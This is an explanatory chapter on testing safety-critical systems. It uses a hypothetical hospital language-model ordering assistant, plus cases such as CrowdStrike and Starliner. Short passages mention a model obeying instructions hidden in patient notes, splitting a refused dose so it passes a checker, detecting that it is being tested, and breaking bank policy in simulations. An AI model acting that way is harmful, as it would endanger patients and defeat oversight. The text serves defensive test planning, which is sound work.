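If the interface sends uncertain orders for extra review, the model's stated confidence has to match its accuracy. Of a thousand orders it rates at 90%, about nine hundred should be right. Telling right answers from wrong ones is a different skill. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured it in 15 current models in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*. Their score is the chance that a model puts more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. Twelve of the models scored below 75%. Even a perfect score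 would not make a model's stated confidence trustworthy, because the model could earn it by reporting 99% whenever it was right and 98% whenever it was wrong.

Finally, the team should run the same case many times. A model that handles a certain note correctly nine times in ten will probably pass a single test of it, but over ten such patients the chance of at least one wrong order is about 65%, if the runs are independent. Guo and colleagues also restarted three models many times from identical points in simulated bank conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke the bank's policies repeatedly, while Claude Fable 5 did so only occasionally. In some runs the model complied at first and broke a rule a step or two later, so a test that stopped after the first action would have missed the violation.

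### Surprises inside a single part

A large language model is one part of the hospital's plan, but it has billions of parts of its own, called parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The Department of Defense points out that these parameters generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs. Designers didn't specify the model's behaviors one by one, so testers have no complete list to check, and some behaviors are discovered only when people use the model. The hospital's model might treat a line in the notes, such as "restart usual tablets", as an instruction addressed to it. It might also propose higher doses when the notes sound urgent. Both faults occur within the model alone, so component testing is the earliest stage that can reveal them.

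Clinicians should therefore spend some of this stage trying to provoke harmful orders without following a script. Whatever they find goes into the hazard list and the verification matrix. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring, because they will have tried a tiny fraction of the possible notes, and some models can detect that they are being tested.

### How well component scores predict system behaviour

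Driving research has studied this question for years because driving models can be tested in two convenient ways. In an offline test, which closely resembles component verification, researchers show the model recorded images and compare its steering with an expert's. In a closed-loop test, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and each action changes the images it receives next.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 models and had them drive through a simulated town not used in training. Among the half with the lowest offline error, the correlation between average squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 in strength, out of a possible 1. Of two models with similar errors, one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The first made large but brief mistakes in turns,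 which barely affected its average error. Leaving out the worse half of the models probably weakened the correlation, but a team choosing between good candidates makes much the same comparison.

The correlation rose to 0.77 when the researchers added recordings from side cameras to the test data, because their views resemble what a car sees after drifting off course. For the hospital, the equivalent would be notes that already contain one of the assistant's own wrong orders.

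*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested offline measures again on longer, harder simulated routes, using 82 variants of a more modern model and a driving score that also penalises infractions. Two measures that had reached about 0.65 in 2018 now reached 0.22 and 0.56. The models, the routes and the outcome measure had all changed, so it is hard to say which change was responsible, but a measure that predicts driving well in one setting can do badly in another. The paper's own measure, which gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. It also did well in small trials with real vehicles, although on longer outdoor routes a plain unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

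The most encouraging figure comes from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*. They collected published results for eight driving methods and compared closed-loop performance with a newer offline score, which combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort over four seconds of planned driving. The rank correlation was 0.90. With eight methods, however, a rough 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98, and Aich and colleagues found the same kind of score a poorer predictor than their own measure. (For the older measure, distance from the recorded path, Wang and colleagues report no significant correlation. Their printed coefficient of −0.36 should be about −0.14 according to their own table, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.)

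The collision part of the newer score had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 on it, so it could hardly separate them. SafeDrive had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because the scoring protocol used for these results reports slow driving separately.

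*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives structural reasons for such gaps. Offline, a model faces only the situations that an expert driver got into, but on the road it also has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. Recorded traffic typically does not react to the model. A safe manoeuvre can also count as an error offline because it differs from the expert's.

Research on AI agents shows a similar gap, though estimates of its size differ. Guo and colleagues tried to predict how well their 15 models would do on simulated banking tasks from their results on seven kinds of benchmark, using only models from other families to make each forecast. The forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the results and an average error of 6.9 points, compared with 8.5 for guessing the average every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest forecast for carrying out the individual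 steps of the work, but the second-lowest result. Adding observations of how the models planned, acted and recovered from errors raised the correlation to 0.78. But those observations came from the same runs as the results, so they are more useful for explaining performance than for forecasting it.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) got much better results than Guo and colleagues with less testing. They used 100 questions that involve no agent work to predict scores on four agent benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 and an average error of 3.8 percentage points. They selected the questions for this purpose, while Guo and colleagues used existing benchmarks. They tested their predictions by leaving out one model at a time, so close relatives of that model may have remained in the data. Component tests chosen to predict performance on a particular task can probably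 do so quite well for familiar kinds of model, but it is less clear how well they would work for a new kind.

Another approach is to replace one component and see what happens to the whole. Zhang and Chang (2026), in *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, examined 94 research results on the decision-making components of agents, and only 33 of them compared outcomes on tasks that the agents had carried out. One of the 94 concerns a component that shortlists tools for an agent. When the right tool was on the list, the agent picked it 93.1% of the time with the new version and 87.1% with the old one. But overall accuracy fell from 73.3% to 71.7%, because the two versions listed the right tool for different sets of requests. The drop is small and may be noise. Zhang and Chang did not choose their cases at random, so such reversals can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

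A component can also be accurate and still do harm. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (Vasudev et al., 2026) studied a critic, a model that watches an agent and intervenes when it predicts failure. On held-out examples, the critic had a 94% chance of rating a failing run as riskier than a successful one. A critic can score well on this measure just by recognising difficult tasks, so *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of the same task. If *p* is the share of runs that would fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that it rescues by intervening, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils, then the success rate changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*. This is a gain only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).

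On a set of questions that agents answered correctly 57–70% of the time without help, no form of intervention improved their results. On simulated household tasks, where 89% of runs failed, the threshold was 82%, and intervention did no harm. That threshold means the critic's interventions were about four and a half times as likely to make a successful run fail as to make a failing run succeed.

The same calculation applies to the dose checker. If 2% of the model's orders are wrong and the checker stops 90% of those, it prevents 18 errors in every thousand orders. It would cause as many errors if its refusals led to a wrong or missed treatment for about 1.8% of the good orders. A fatal overdose is worse than a delayed painkiller, so the real threshold depends on which errors occur. Testing the checker alone cannot show whether it prevents more harm than it causes, because the share of wrong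 orders depends on the language model, and the harm from a refusal depends on what the doctor does next.

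## Integration testing: joining parts step by step

Once the dose checker and the language model have passed their own tests, the team connects them. Integration testing checks for faults in the communication between parts, such as a number sent without its unit, or a reply that arrives after the sender has timed out and retried.

### The cycle for each new part

Every time the team adds a part, it prepares, runs the tests and reviews the results before adding another.

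Preparation starts from the records of component verification. The team freezes the version of each part and reviews the assumptions that no part can check for itself, such as that the weights the checker receives are in kilograms. For each assumption, someone has to name the part that makes it true. If that part is the admissions form, and the form accepts pounds, the team has found a fault without running anything. The team also writes down the result it expects from each test and arranges to record every message at both ends of the new connection. With a record from only one end, a missing unit of measurement shows up as a strange dose, and nobody can tell which side lost the unit.

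The testers first run one ordinary order, because if that fails there is little point in trying the rest. Then they rerun the tests that the smaller assembly passed, to see whether the new part has disturbed anything. After that they try to break the new connection by delaying a reply by ten seconds, cutting it off halfway, or delivering it twice.

In the review, the team explains every difference between the expected and actual results, including failures that disappear on the second attempt. Such failures usually mean that the outcome depends on something the testers did not control, often timing. If a developer changes a part to fix a fault, the team repeats that part's component tests before adding anything else.

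### Why not join everything at once

The CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, warns in its 2024 guidance against going straight from tested parts to the whole system, because the source of an emergent behaviour then becomes hard to find. If a team connects ten parts at once and the system misbehaves, any of 45 pairs could be responsible. If the team adds the tenth part to nine that already work together, only nine pairs are new. For faults that need three parts, there are 120 possible trios in the first case and 36 new ones in the second.

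Joining parts one by one introduces the pairs in small groups, so each failure has only a few possible causes. The team still has to work through all 45 pairs by the end.

These counts can be too high or too low. In a chain where each part exchanges messages only with its neighbours, ten parts have nine designed connections, and the tenth part adds only one. But parts can also affect each other without a designed connection when they share a processor, a network or a database. The tenth part may also expose a hidden defect in the first nine by sending them input they have not received before.

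If testers can switch off any part of a large assembly and reproduce the failure every time, they can find one faulty pair among ten parts in at most eight runs by repeatedly halving the group of suspects. Few systems meet both conditions. The hospital's interface does nothing useful without a record to write to, and the language model may produce the bad order in only one run out of fifty. At that rate, testers would have to repeat each of the eight runs about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure if the faulty pair is present. Two faults with the same symptom are even harder to debug, because a developer can fix one of them correctly and see no improvement.

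### Joining order and stand-ins

Engineers can work from the bottom up, starting with the parts that others depend on, or from the top down, starting with the part that directs the rest. They can also start with the most dangerous connection, because a serious fault there may force a redesign. For the hospital, the bottom-up and most-dangerous-first approaches give the same starting point. Everything else depends on the record, and a unit lost in its dose field could multiply a dose by a thousand, so the team would first join the interface to the record and then add the checker.

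There is a good case for adding the language model last. The other parts should give the same reply to the same input, so testers who have already seen them behave consistently can attribute new variation to the model. The drawback is that the team learns late how the model's real orders affect the other parts. It can learn some of this sooner by feeding the earlier assemblies orders that the model wrote during component verification, but recorded orders don't show how the model responds to a refusal. The team has to connect the model to find out, for example, whether it will split a refused dose into two orders that each pass.

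Until a part is available, programmers test with a stand-in, called a stub if it answers requests and a driver if it sends them. Stand-ins remain useful after the real part arrives because testers can make them produce faults on demand. It would be difficult to make the hospital's record system reply after exactly eleven seconds or confirm the same order twice, but a stub can do either in every test.

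People who write a stand-in for a missing part can build in their own mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose the interface team sends digoxin doses as bare numbers in micrograms, but the real record reads them as milligrams. If the team's imitation record also assumes micrograms, an order passes every test and still reaches the real record as a thousandfold overdose. It is safer for the team that owns the real part to supply the stand-in, and for testers to run the same checks against both. Even a good stand-in leaves the real part untested. The full-flight simulations for Ariane 5 used a stand-in for the inertial reference system, so they never ran its faulty code.

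### What to test at each connection

The CDAO's guidance lists five activities for this stage: testing functionality, reliability, security, compatibility and interoperability. Functionality testing checks whether the joined parts do their job together, for example by carrying a digoxin order into the record with the dose unchanged. Reliability testing checks whether they keep doing it. Testers might send thousands of orders through the assembly, cut the connection in the middle of one, and check that the interrupted order arrives exactly once.

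Joining parts changes security, because every connection gives attackers a possible way in. A language model that obeys an instruction hidden in a patient's notes produces bad text when it runs alone, but creates a pending order once it is connected to the interface. Testers should plant such instructions at this stage, even if component testers have already tried them, and see how far the effects spread.

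Parts are compatible if they can run in the same environment without interfering with each other, and interoperable if they can exchange information and use it correctly. The checker and the interface may be incompatible if they need different versions of one software library. The digoxin order is a failure of interoperability because the number arrives intact but has a different meaning in the record. Timing errors can arise in a similar way. *Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models* (2020) mentions a US Army study that found timing errors in software whose components were built on inconsistent assumptions about how they would communicate. In the hospital, one program might send a kidney result only when it changes, while another treats an hour without a result as a fault.

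### Interface errors on Voyager and Galileo

Lutz (1993) examined software errors found during integration and system testing of two NASA space projects, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo were safety-related, meaning they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. The blog post *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (acolyer, 2017) describes how Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that led to it, and then to the flaw in the development process that made the mistake likely.

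Lutz sorted the program faults into four kinds: the software did the wrong thing, left out a required operation (often a check that incoming data was reasonable), used a wrong value in a condition or limit, or interacted incorrectly with another component. Interaction faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between a development team and other groups, often systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team. The underlying problems were undocumented hardware behaviour and interface specifications that nobody had written down or passed on.

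The Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signals fit this pattern. *Compositional Formal Analysis Based on Conventional Engineering Models* argues that a formal model of the legs could have given the software engineers what the leg engineers knew, and let a computer detect the conflict. It also concedes that current formal methods are not geared toward joining components from different organisations, as most hospitals do.

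Lutz may not support the claim that most dangerous errors are interface errors. Packt's *Real-World Interfacing*, a textbook chapter, gives a combined figure of 44% for misunderstood interface requirements and missing robustness requirements, so the share for interfaces alone must be smaller. A later review of spacecraft development, in a NASA (2013) article, is ambiguous in the same way because it traced most of 130 root causes to inadequate understanding of "a function or interface", rather than to coding errors. Testers also found all the errors in Lutz's data, so the data can't show what kinds escaped testing.

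The finding about communication is more useful for planning tests. If one team writes the interface, its specification and its tests, all three can contain the same misunderstanding. Lutz recommends informal communication between teams and telling both developers and testers about changes in requirements, because a change that seems to involve one component often affects others later. The hospital could ask the interface team and the owners of the record to write down separately what "125" in the dose field means. This would take a few minutes and could expose the digoxin fault before anyone simulates an order.

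### Combinatorial testing

Even a well-understood connection can have more combinations of conditions than anyone can test. Ten on/off settings have 1,024 combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by relying on the observation that most failures need only a few conditions to coincide. Kuhn (2012) describes a failure that occurred when an altitude adjustment was set to 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. Any test with both conditions would have triggered it, whatever the other settings were.

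Testers can therefore aim to include every pair of values in at least one test. Three settings with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to cover all the pairs:

| Test | Record's reply | Unit of the dose | Type of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Milligrams | New |
| 2 | Fast | Micrograms | Amended |
| 3 | Slow | Milligrams | Amended |
| 4 | Slow | Micrograms | New |

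The tests cover all four combinations of values for each pair of the three settings. But no test combines a slow reply, a dose in micrograms and an amended order, so the tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are present.

Covering every three-way combination of settings takes more tests than covering every pair, but far fewer than trying everything. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows a set of 13 tests that does this for ten on/off settings. There are 120 ways to choose three settings out of ten, and each group of three has eight possible combinations of values, which makes 960 combinations to cover. Thirteen tests can cover them all because each test covers 120 at once. With 34 on/off settings, 33 tests are enough, while trying every combination would take about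 17 billion.

The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to *v*ᵗ log *n*, where *n* is the number of settings, *v* is the number of values each can take, and *t* is the number of settings in each combination. Adding settings therefore requires few extra tests, but moving from three-way to four-way coverage multiplies the number of tests by about *v*.

How many conditions testers should combine depends on how many it takes to cause real failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) analysed 329 error reports from the development and integration testing of a large NASA system for scientific data. They compared the results with earlier studies of medical device recalls, a web browser and a web server. The table uses figures from the 2010 guide to show the percentage of failures that needed no more than the given number of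 conditions.

| Conditions | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it, and 97% of the medical device failures needed only one or two, even though these were finished products and testing should already have removed the easiest faults to trigger. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* concludes that testing all four-way to six-way combinations can be "effectively exhaustive", but adds "within reason!" and acknowledges that nothing guarantees finding every defect.

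Only 109 of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices included enough information to count the conditions behind the failure, and a failure that needed nine of them might well be among those nobody could explain. Some of the higher counts for browsers and servers may instead be too high, because the researchers counted doubtful conditions as necessary when a report was unclear.

Kuhn and colleagues cite a more worrying result for integration testing, from the Remote Agent, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Testing all pairs of input values found over 80% of the bugs that affected whether the software could reach a plan or whether the plan was correct, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. This is only one system, but the result is a reason to test combinations of three or more values when testing an interface.

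A test set also covers only the values that testers list. Kuhn and colleagues classify the Ariane 5 accident as a failure with a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than on earlier rockets. If the testers had listed only Ariane 4 velocities, even six-way coverage would have missed it. Testers must also know the correct result for each test, which is easy when checking whether a dose arrives unchanged but much harder when the language model has to propose the dose.

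The order of events also complicates testing. A new kidney result is harmless before an approval but may be dangerous just after it, and a table of settings doesn't capture the difference. Kuhn and colleagues accept that their method may be less effective for software whose behaviour depends on sequences, but testers can design sequences on the same principle. If they run a list of events once forwards and once backwards, every pair of events occurs in both orders, though some backward sequences will be impossible, such as a pharmacist approving an order before it exists.

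Combinatorial tests can help trace a fault in a product whose code the hospital can't read. The testers list the combinations that occur in failing tests and cross off any that also occur in a passing test. The 2010 guide warns that this usually leaves several possible causes, and recommends ordinary debugging for anyone who has the code. The procedure is less reliable when the assembly includes a language model, because a combination that passed once may fail the next time.

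### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The update went to the company's Falcon sensor, a program that watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. Besides releasing new versions of the sensor's code, CrowdStrike sends out files of matching rules so that it can respond to new attacks without changing the code. A component called the Content Interpreter reads these files.

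CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. In February 2024 the company introduced a new type of rule to detect attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate with each other. The rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor code supplied the interpreter with only 20 values.

The mismatch survived several rounds of testing because the rules in those tests had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the missing value. The automated tests consisted of 12 fixed cases with hand-picked rules, all of which had the wildcard. A separate stress test, which used a rule designed to match any possible value, also passed. The first several rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers worked too, so by July the company had five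 months of successful operation that had never tested the 21st field.

Then CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific value in that field. A program called the Content Validator checked the rules before release, but it assumed the interpreter would receive 21 values, so it approved them. On customers' computers, the interpreter tried to read the 21st value from a list of 20. The code didn't check the list's length, so the interpreter read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

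The validator was in effect a stand-in for the interpreter, and it contained the definition's mistake. CrowdStrike concluded that validation should include testing rules in the interpreter itself. It now tests every new rule instead of relying on a test of the first rule of each type.

A specific value in the 21st field was enough to trigger this fault, which makes it a single-condition fault in Kuhn and colleagues' terms. Testing each field once with a specific value would have caused the crash in the laboratory, and CrowdStrike now requires such tests for every field. Comparing the two counts automatically while building the code would have been simpler still. The company wrote that check on the day of the outage and had it in use eight days later.

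The outage also complicates the advice to suspect the newest part first. The newest part was the rule file, and withdrawing it would protect any computer that had not yet received it. But the file followed the definition, and the defect had been in the sensor since February. If the developers had only withdrawn the file, the next rule with a specific value in that field would have caused the same crash.

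CrowdStrike's last finding was that new rules should go out in stages. A small group of computers now receives each rule first, and successively larger groups follow if the data from earlier groups look normal. Customers can also choose when and where to accept these updates. If the first group had held 1% of the affected machines, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million, as long as CrowdStrike waited for the results before continuing. The wait could probably have been short, because each computer crashed the next time Windows reported an event of the relevant kind. But a short wait could miss a fault that took a week to fill the memory. Delay also leaves computers exposed to the new attacks that the rules are meant to counter, and the last group is exposed longest.

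This is the company's own account, published when the two outside firms it had hired to review its code and quality process had only just started. The explanation of the crash is well supported, because the report includes a memory record from an affected computer. The account of how the testing went wrong is harder for an outsider to check.

The hospital checker's table of dose limits is much like CrowdStrike's file. Pharmacists will update it whenever they add a drug, and although the table isn't code, a new entry can expose a fault in the checker even when every column has an entry of the right type. Suppose one column gives the maximum length of treatment, and every entry so far has been "any". The first drug with a real limit will also be the first test of whether the checker reads that column. The pharmacists should run each new table through the checker itself, with orders just inside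 and just outside every limit they have changed, and then use it on one ward before sending it to the other.

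## System testing: running the whole system under controlled conditions

In system testing, testers run the hospital's assistant all the way from patients' notes to active orders, but the patients are invented, a tester plays the pharmacist, and no drug reaches anyone. The test will miss any fault that depends on something the builders left out of the test environment.

### From simulation to a closed site

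Teams usually start with simulation, running the real software in a computer-generated environment. They then run the software on its real equipment but keep the environment simulated, which is called hardware-in-the-loop testing. Finally, they take the system to a closed site, such as a test track, where everything is physical but the testers decide who and what else is there.

| Set-up | What is real | What it can newly reveal | At the hospital |
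|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | Faults in rare or dangerous situations, because testers can run thousands of variations | All the programs on a test computer, with invented patients |
| Real equipment, simulated surroundings | The software and the machines it runs on | Delays, overloads, and equipment that doesn't match its description | The ward's own computers and network, connected to a copy of the record |
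| Closed site | Everything except the events, which testers stage | Physical effects and working habits that nobody put in the simulator | An unused ward, with staff playing patients and colleagues |

The usual reason for beginning with simulation, given in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026), is that exhaustive real-world testing of automated vehicles is costly, impractical and dangerous. In simulation, a pedestrian can step in front of a car a thousand times without anyone being hurt. Tests on real equipment then show whether the software still works at the speed and with the sensors it will have in operation. The turntable test that nobody ran for Ariane 5 would have been a test on real equipment.

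Not every test has to go through all three. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) proposes a method for assigning test cases for automated vehicles to different test benches. At the hospital, a simulation is enough to check that an expired order disappears from the queue, but testing whether a nurse can read the warning from the bedside requires a physical bedside. When something fails at the closed site, teams go back and try to reproduce it in simulation, where they can vary the conditions more easily. If they can't reproduce it, the simulator probably has a fault as well.

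### Checking a simulator against reality

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests of an automated car in a simulator and on a track. They built a digital copy of part of a Californian test site, including the bumps in the road. The car, a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Apollo, had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and then walked on. Each test had three settings: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian, a limit that extends about 40 centimetres beyond the bumper directly in front of the car.

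The researchers simulated 1,294 variations, and about 2% were unsafe. They chose seven to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a dummy across the road. About eight people took half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day to do around 25 runs.

| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
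| Safe, but with settings close to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, and surrounded by safe settings | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track runs therefore confirmed 62.5% of the unsafe predictions and 93.3% of the safe ones. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are wide, roughly 24% to 91% and 68% to nearly 100%, and even these assume that repeated runs of the same test are independent. But the simulator was clearly useful for choosing tests. If 2% of variations were also unsafe on the track, a team picking variations at random would find about one failure every two days.

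The single unsafe run among the tests that had looked safe is more worrying. In simulation, the car and the pedestrian stayed 5.85 metres apart. On the track, one run brought them within 1.94 metres, while the other two runs stayed above 5.7. A team that ran this test only once would probably have missed the problem. The simulated distance would not have revealed it either, because it was larger than in one of the two tests that the researchers considered robustly safe. The better clue was that similar settings had produced failures.

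Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took the settings achieved in four of the track runs and simulated each run five times. They measured the largest deviation between two paths on a scale where one unit is a metre or a second. Real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by 1 to 4. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The researchers concluded that their simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

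The software dates from January 2019, so these numbers are a poor guide to current vehicles or simulators. The method has aged better, and a team could adapt it as follows:

1. Decide which properties the simulator will be used to judge, and how large an error would matter.
2. Choose cases that the simulator rates as unsafe, borderline and safe.
3. Run each case several times in simulation and in reality.
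4. Record the conditions that the real runs achieved, and simulate those.
5. Compare the outcomes as well as the details, using runs that nobody used to adjust the simulator.
6. Repeat the comparison after any important change to the simulator or the system.

A team that tests only predicted failures on the track learns how many of the simulator's warnings are false, but not which dangers the simulator misses. Teams may be tempted to leave out the cases the simulator predicts are safe because track time is expensive and those cases will probably pass.

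The hospital can do much of this with old records. It could replay a past week of orders and laboratory results through the simulated ward and compare the delays with those in the real logs. If the simulated laboratory always sends results in order, while the real one sometimes sends a correction three hours later, the test will miss the kind of fault this stage should find.

### The X-62A: from simulated dogfights to real ones

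A newer comparison between simulation and reality comes from military aviation, although public accounts don't quantify the gap. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes a programme that the Pentagon's advanced research agency began in 2019 to develop AI for air combat. In August 2020, AI agents fought each other in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. In December 2022, four teams flew their software on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate how other aircraft handle.

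The programme had planned to fly smaller aircraft in between, but it skipped that phase, which DARPA says saved a year or more. Two precautions limited the risk. A safety pilot was on board to take control if anything went wrong. On the first flights the opponents and weapons were still simulated, so a mistake by the AI in the fight could not lead to a collision with another aircraft. The flights produced no major problems, but the results differed in some ways from the simulations, as the programme's manager had expected.

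The team then made the flights harder. According to Defense News (2024), the X-62A first flew defensively to build confidence in its flight safety before it attacked. The jets eventually passed nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, the month the X-62A flew against a live aircraft. Two pilots on board monitored the systems and switched between AI agents, but they never had to take over.

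That is an impressive record, but the 21 flights did not all test the same system. Edwards Air Force Base, where they took place, reports changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. The last version had flown far less than the programme as a whole. The flights are therefore better evidence for the way the team worked and the safeguards around the AI than for that final version.

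The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with letting engineers update an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. This works only if the protection doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. The hospital could do something similar by keeping the dose checker the same while changing the language model behind it, though each new model would need its own results. The flights don't show how an ordinary squadron pilot would supervise the AI, because the people on board were there to watch it.

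### Full-length runs and the Starliner flight

A test can include every part of a system and still leave out the passage of time. In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on an uncrewed test flight to the International Space Station. Its clock was wrong by 11 hours, so the capsule missed a crucial engine burn, ended up in the wrong orbit and never docked.

NASA and Boeing set up an independent team to review the flight. It investigated the clock error, a second software error and an unexpected loss of communication with the ground. The clock error came from the interaction between the capsule and its rocket. Starliner had read the time from the rocket too early, about 11 hours before launch. The second error concerned the thruster valves. *Boeing defends Starliner space capsule ground tests after problematic debut flight* reports that it could have caused a collision in space.

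Before the flight, Boeing had not tested the software in one continuous run covering the roughly 48 hours from launch to docking. Inter Press Service reports that Boeing divided the test into chunks, the first of which ran from launch until the capsule separated from the rocket. A wrong clock would have made little visible difference during that chunk, because the rocket was doing the flying. If the next chunk then started with a correct clock, as a fresh test set-up normally would, instead of the wrong one left by the first chunk, both chunks could pass despite the fault.

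Members of NASA's safety advisory panel said they were surprised that Boeing had not done a full end-to-end test with the rocket in its integration laboratory, and said such a test might have caught the problems. The review found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing, according to GeekWire, and NASA classified the flight as a "high-visibility close call". The review first produced 61 recommendations, and SpaceNews reports another 19 on the communication problems. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* describes the recommendation most relevant here, which was to run an end-to-end test before every flight with as much flight hardware as possible.

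Testing in segments is still useful because a team can't repeat a 48-hour run every time it changes a line of code. But each segment should start from the state the previous one ended in, including the clock, the queues and any errors, and testers should check that state as well as whether the segment reached its goal. Comparing the capsule's clock with the expected time at the end of the first segment would have exposed this fault. The team still needs at least one uninterrupted run, because nobody can list in advance everything that one segment passes to the next.

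An end-to-end run won't find every problem. Starliner first carried astronauts in June 2024, on a mission planned to last 8 to 14 days. Propulsion problems extended the flight to 93 days, and NASA later declared it a Type A mishap, its most serious category. *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) lists hardware failures, qualification gaps and cultural problems among the findings. Running the software from launch to docking on the ground can't replace qualification, the testing that shows hardware can withstand the conditions of its use.

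For the hospital, a full-length run lasts at least one day. The assistant proposes an order at seven, a new kidney result arrives at half past eight, the pharmacist approves the order at nine, and the nurse gives the drug at noon. If testers reset the patient's data before each step, the dose checker always has a current result and the dangerous order never appears. The run should also pass midnight, when the date changes, and include a change of shift. Speeding up the clock shortens the run, though it can disturb the delays that cause timing faults. Some AI agents now work on a job for longer than any practical test can run. This is one reason to follow testing with limited use, as OpenAI did when it gave a long-running model to some of its staff.

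### Injected faults and adversarial testing

If everything works during a full-length run, testers learn little about the safeguards, because nothing has triggered them. Testers can trigger them with fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose. They first write down how the system should respond, then cause the fault, confirm that it took effect, and watch until the system recovers. The confirmation is easy to forget, but without it a pass may only mean that the fault never happened.

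Suppose the testers stop the dose checker while ten orders are waiting. All ten should stay pending, and the pharmacist should see a clear message. If the interface approves an order because the checker hasn't responded, the testers have found a dangerous fault. After restarting the checker, they should confirm that it checks each order once, against current results, because orders queued before the failure are the most likely to carry old data.

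Testers also need to make backups and safeguards fail on purpose. A test that switched off one of Ariane 5's two guidance units would have passed, since the other would have taken over. The real fault disabled both because they ran identical software on the same flight. Testers should therefore give every backup the same bad input, or disable one safeguard to see what the next one catches. On the hospital's unused ward, they could let some known overdoses past the checker and see whether a pharmacist stops them.

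Adversarial testing looks for situations in which the system performs badly. Software can do much of the searching. In the driving study, a program sampled different settings, simulated each one and calculated how close it came to breaking the safety rule. Fremont and colleagues found no simple relation between the settings and the collisions, so a few hand-picked tests could easily have missed the dangerous region. People are better at inventing situations that no setting describes. For example, a clinician might put two patients with the same surname on one ward and transfer one of them halfway through an order. Testers should also combine attacks with faults, because an instruction hidden in a patient's notes may have no effect while the checker is running but a serious one while it is down.

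The number of failures that such a search finds is not a failure rate, because the testers were looking for failures. Even the 2% in the driving study applies to settings that a computer drew evenly from fixed ranges, and the timing of real pedestrians' hesitations doesn't follow that pattern.

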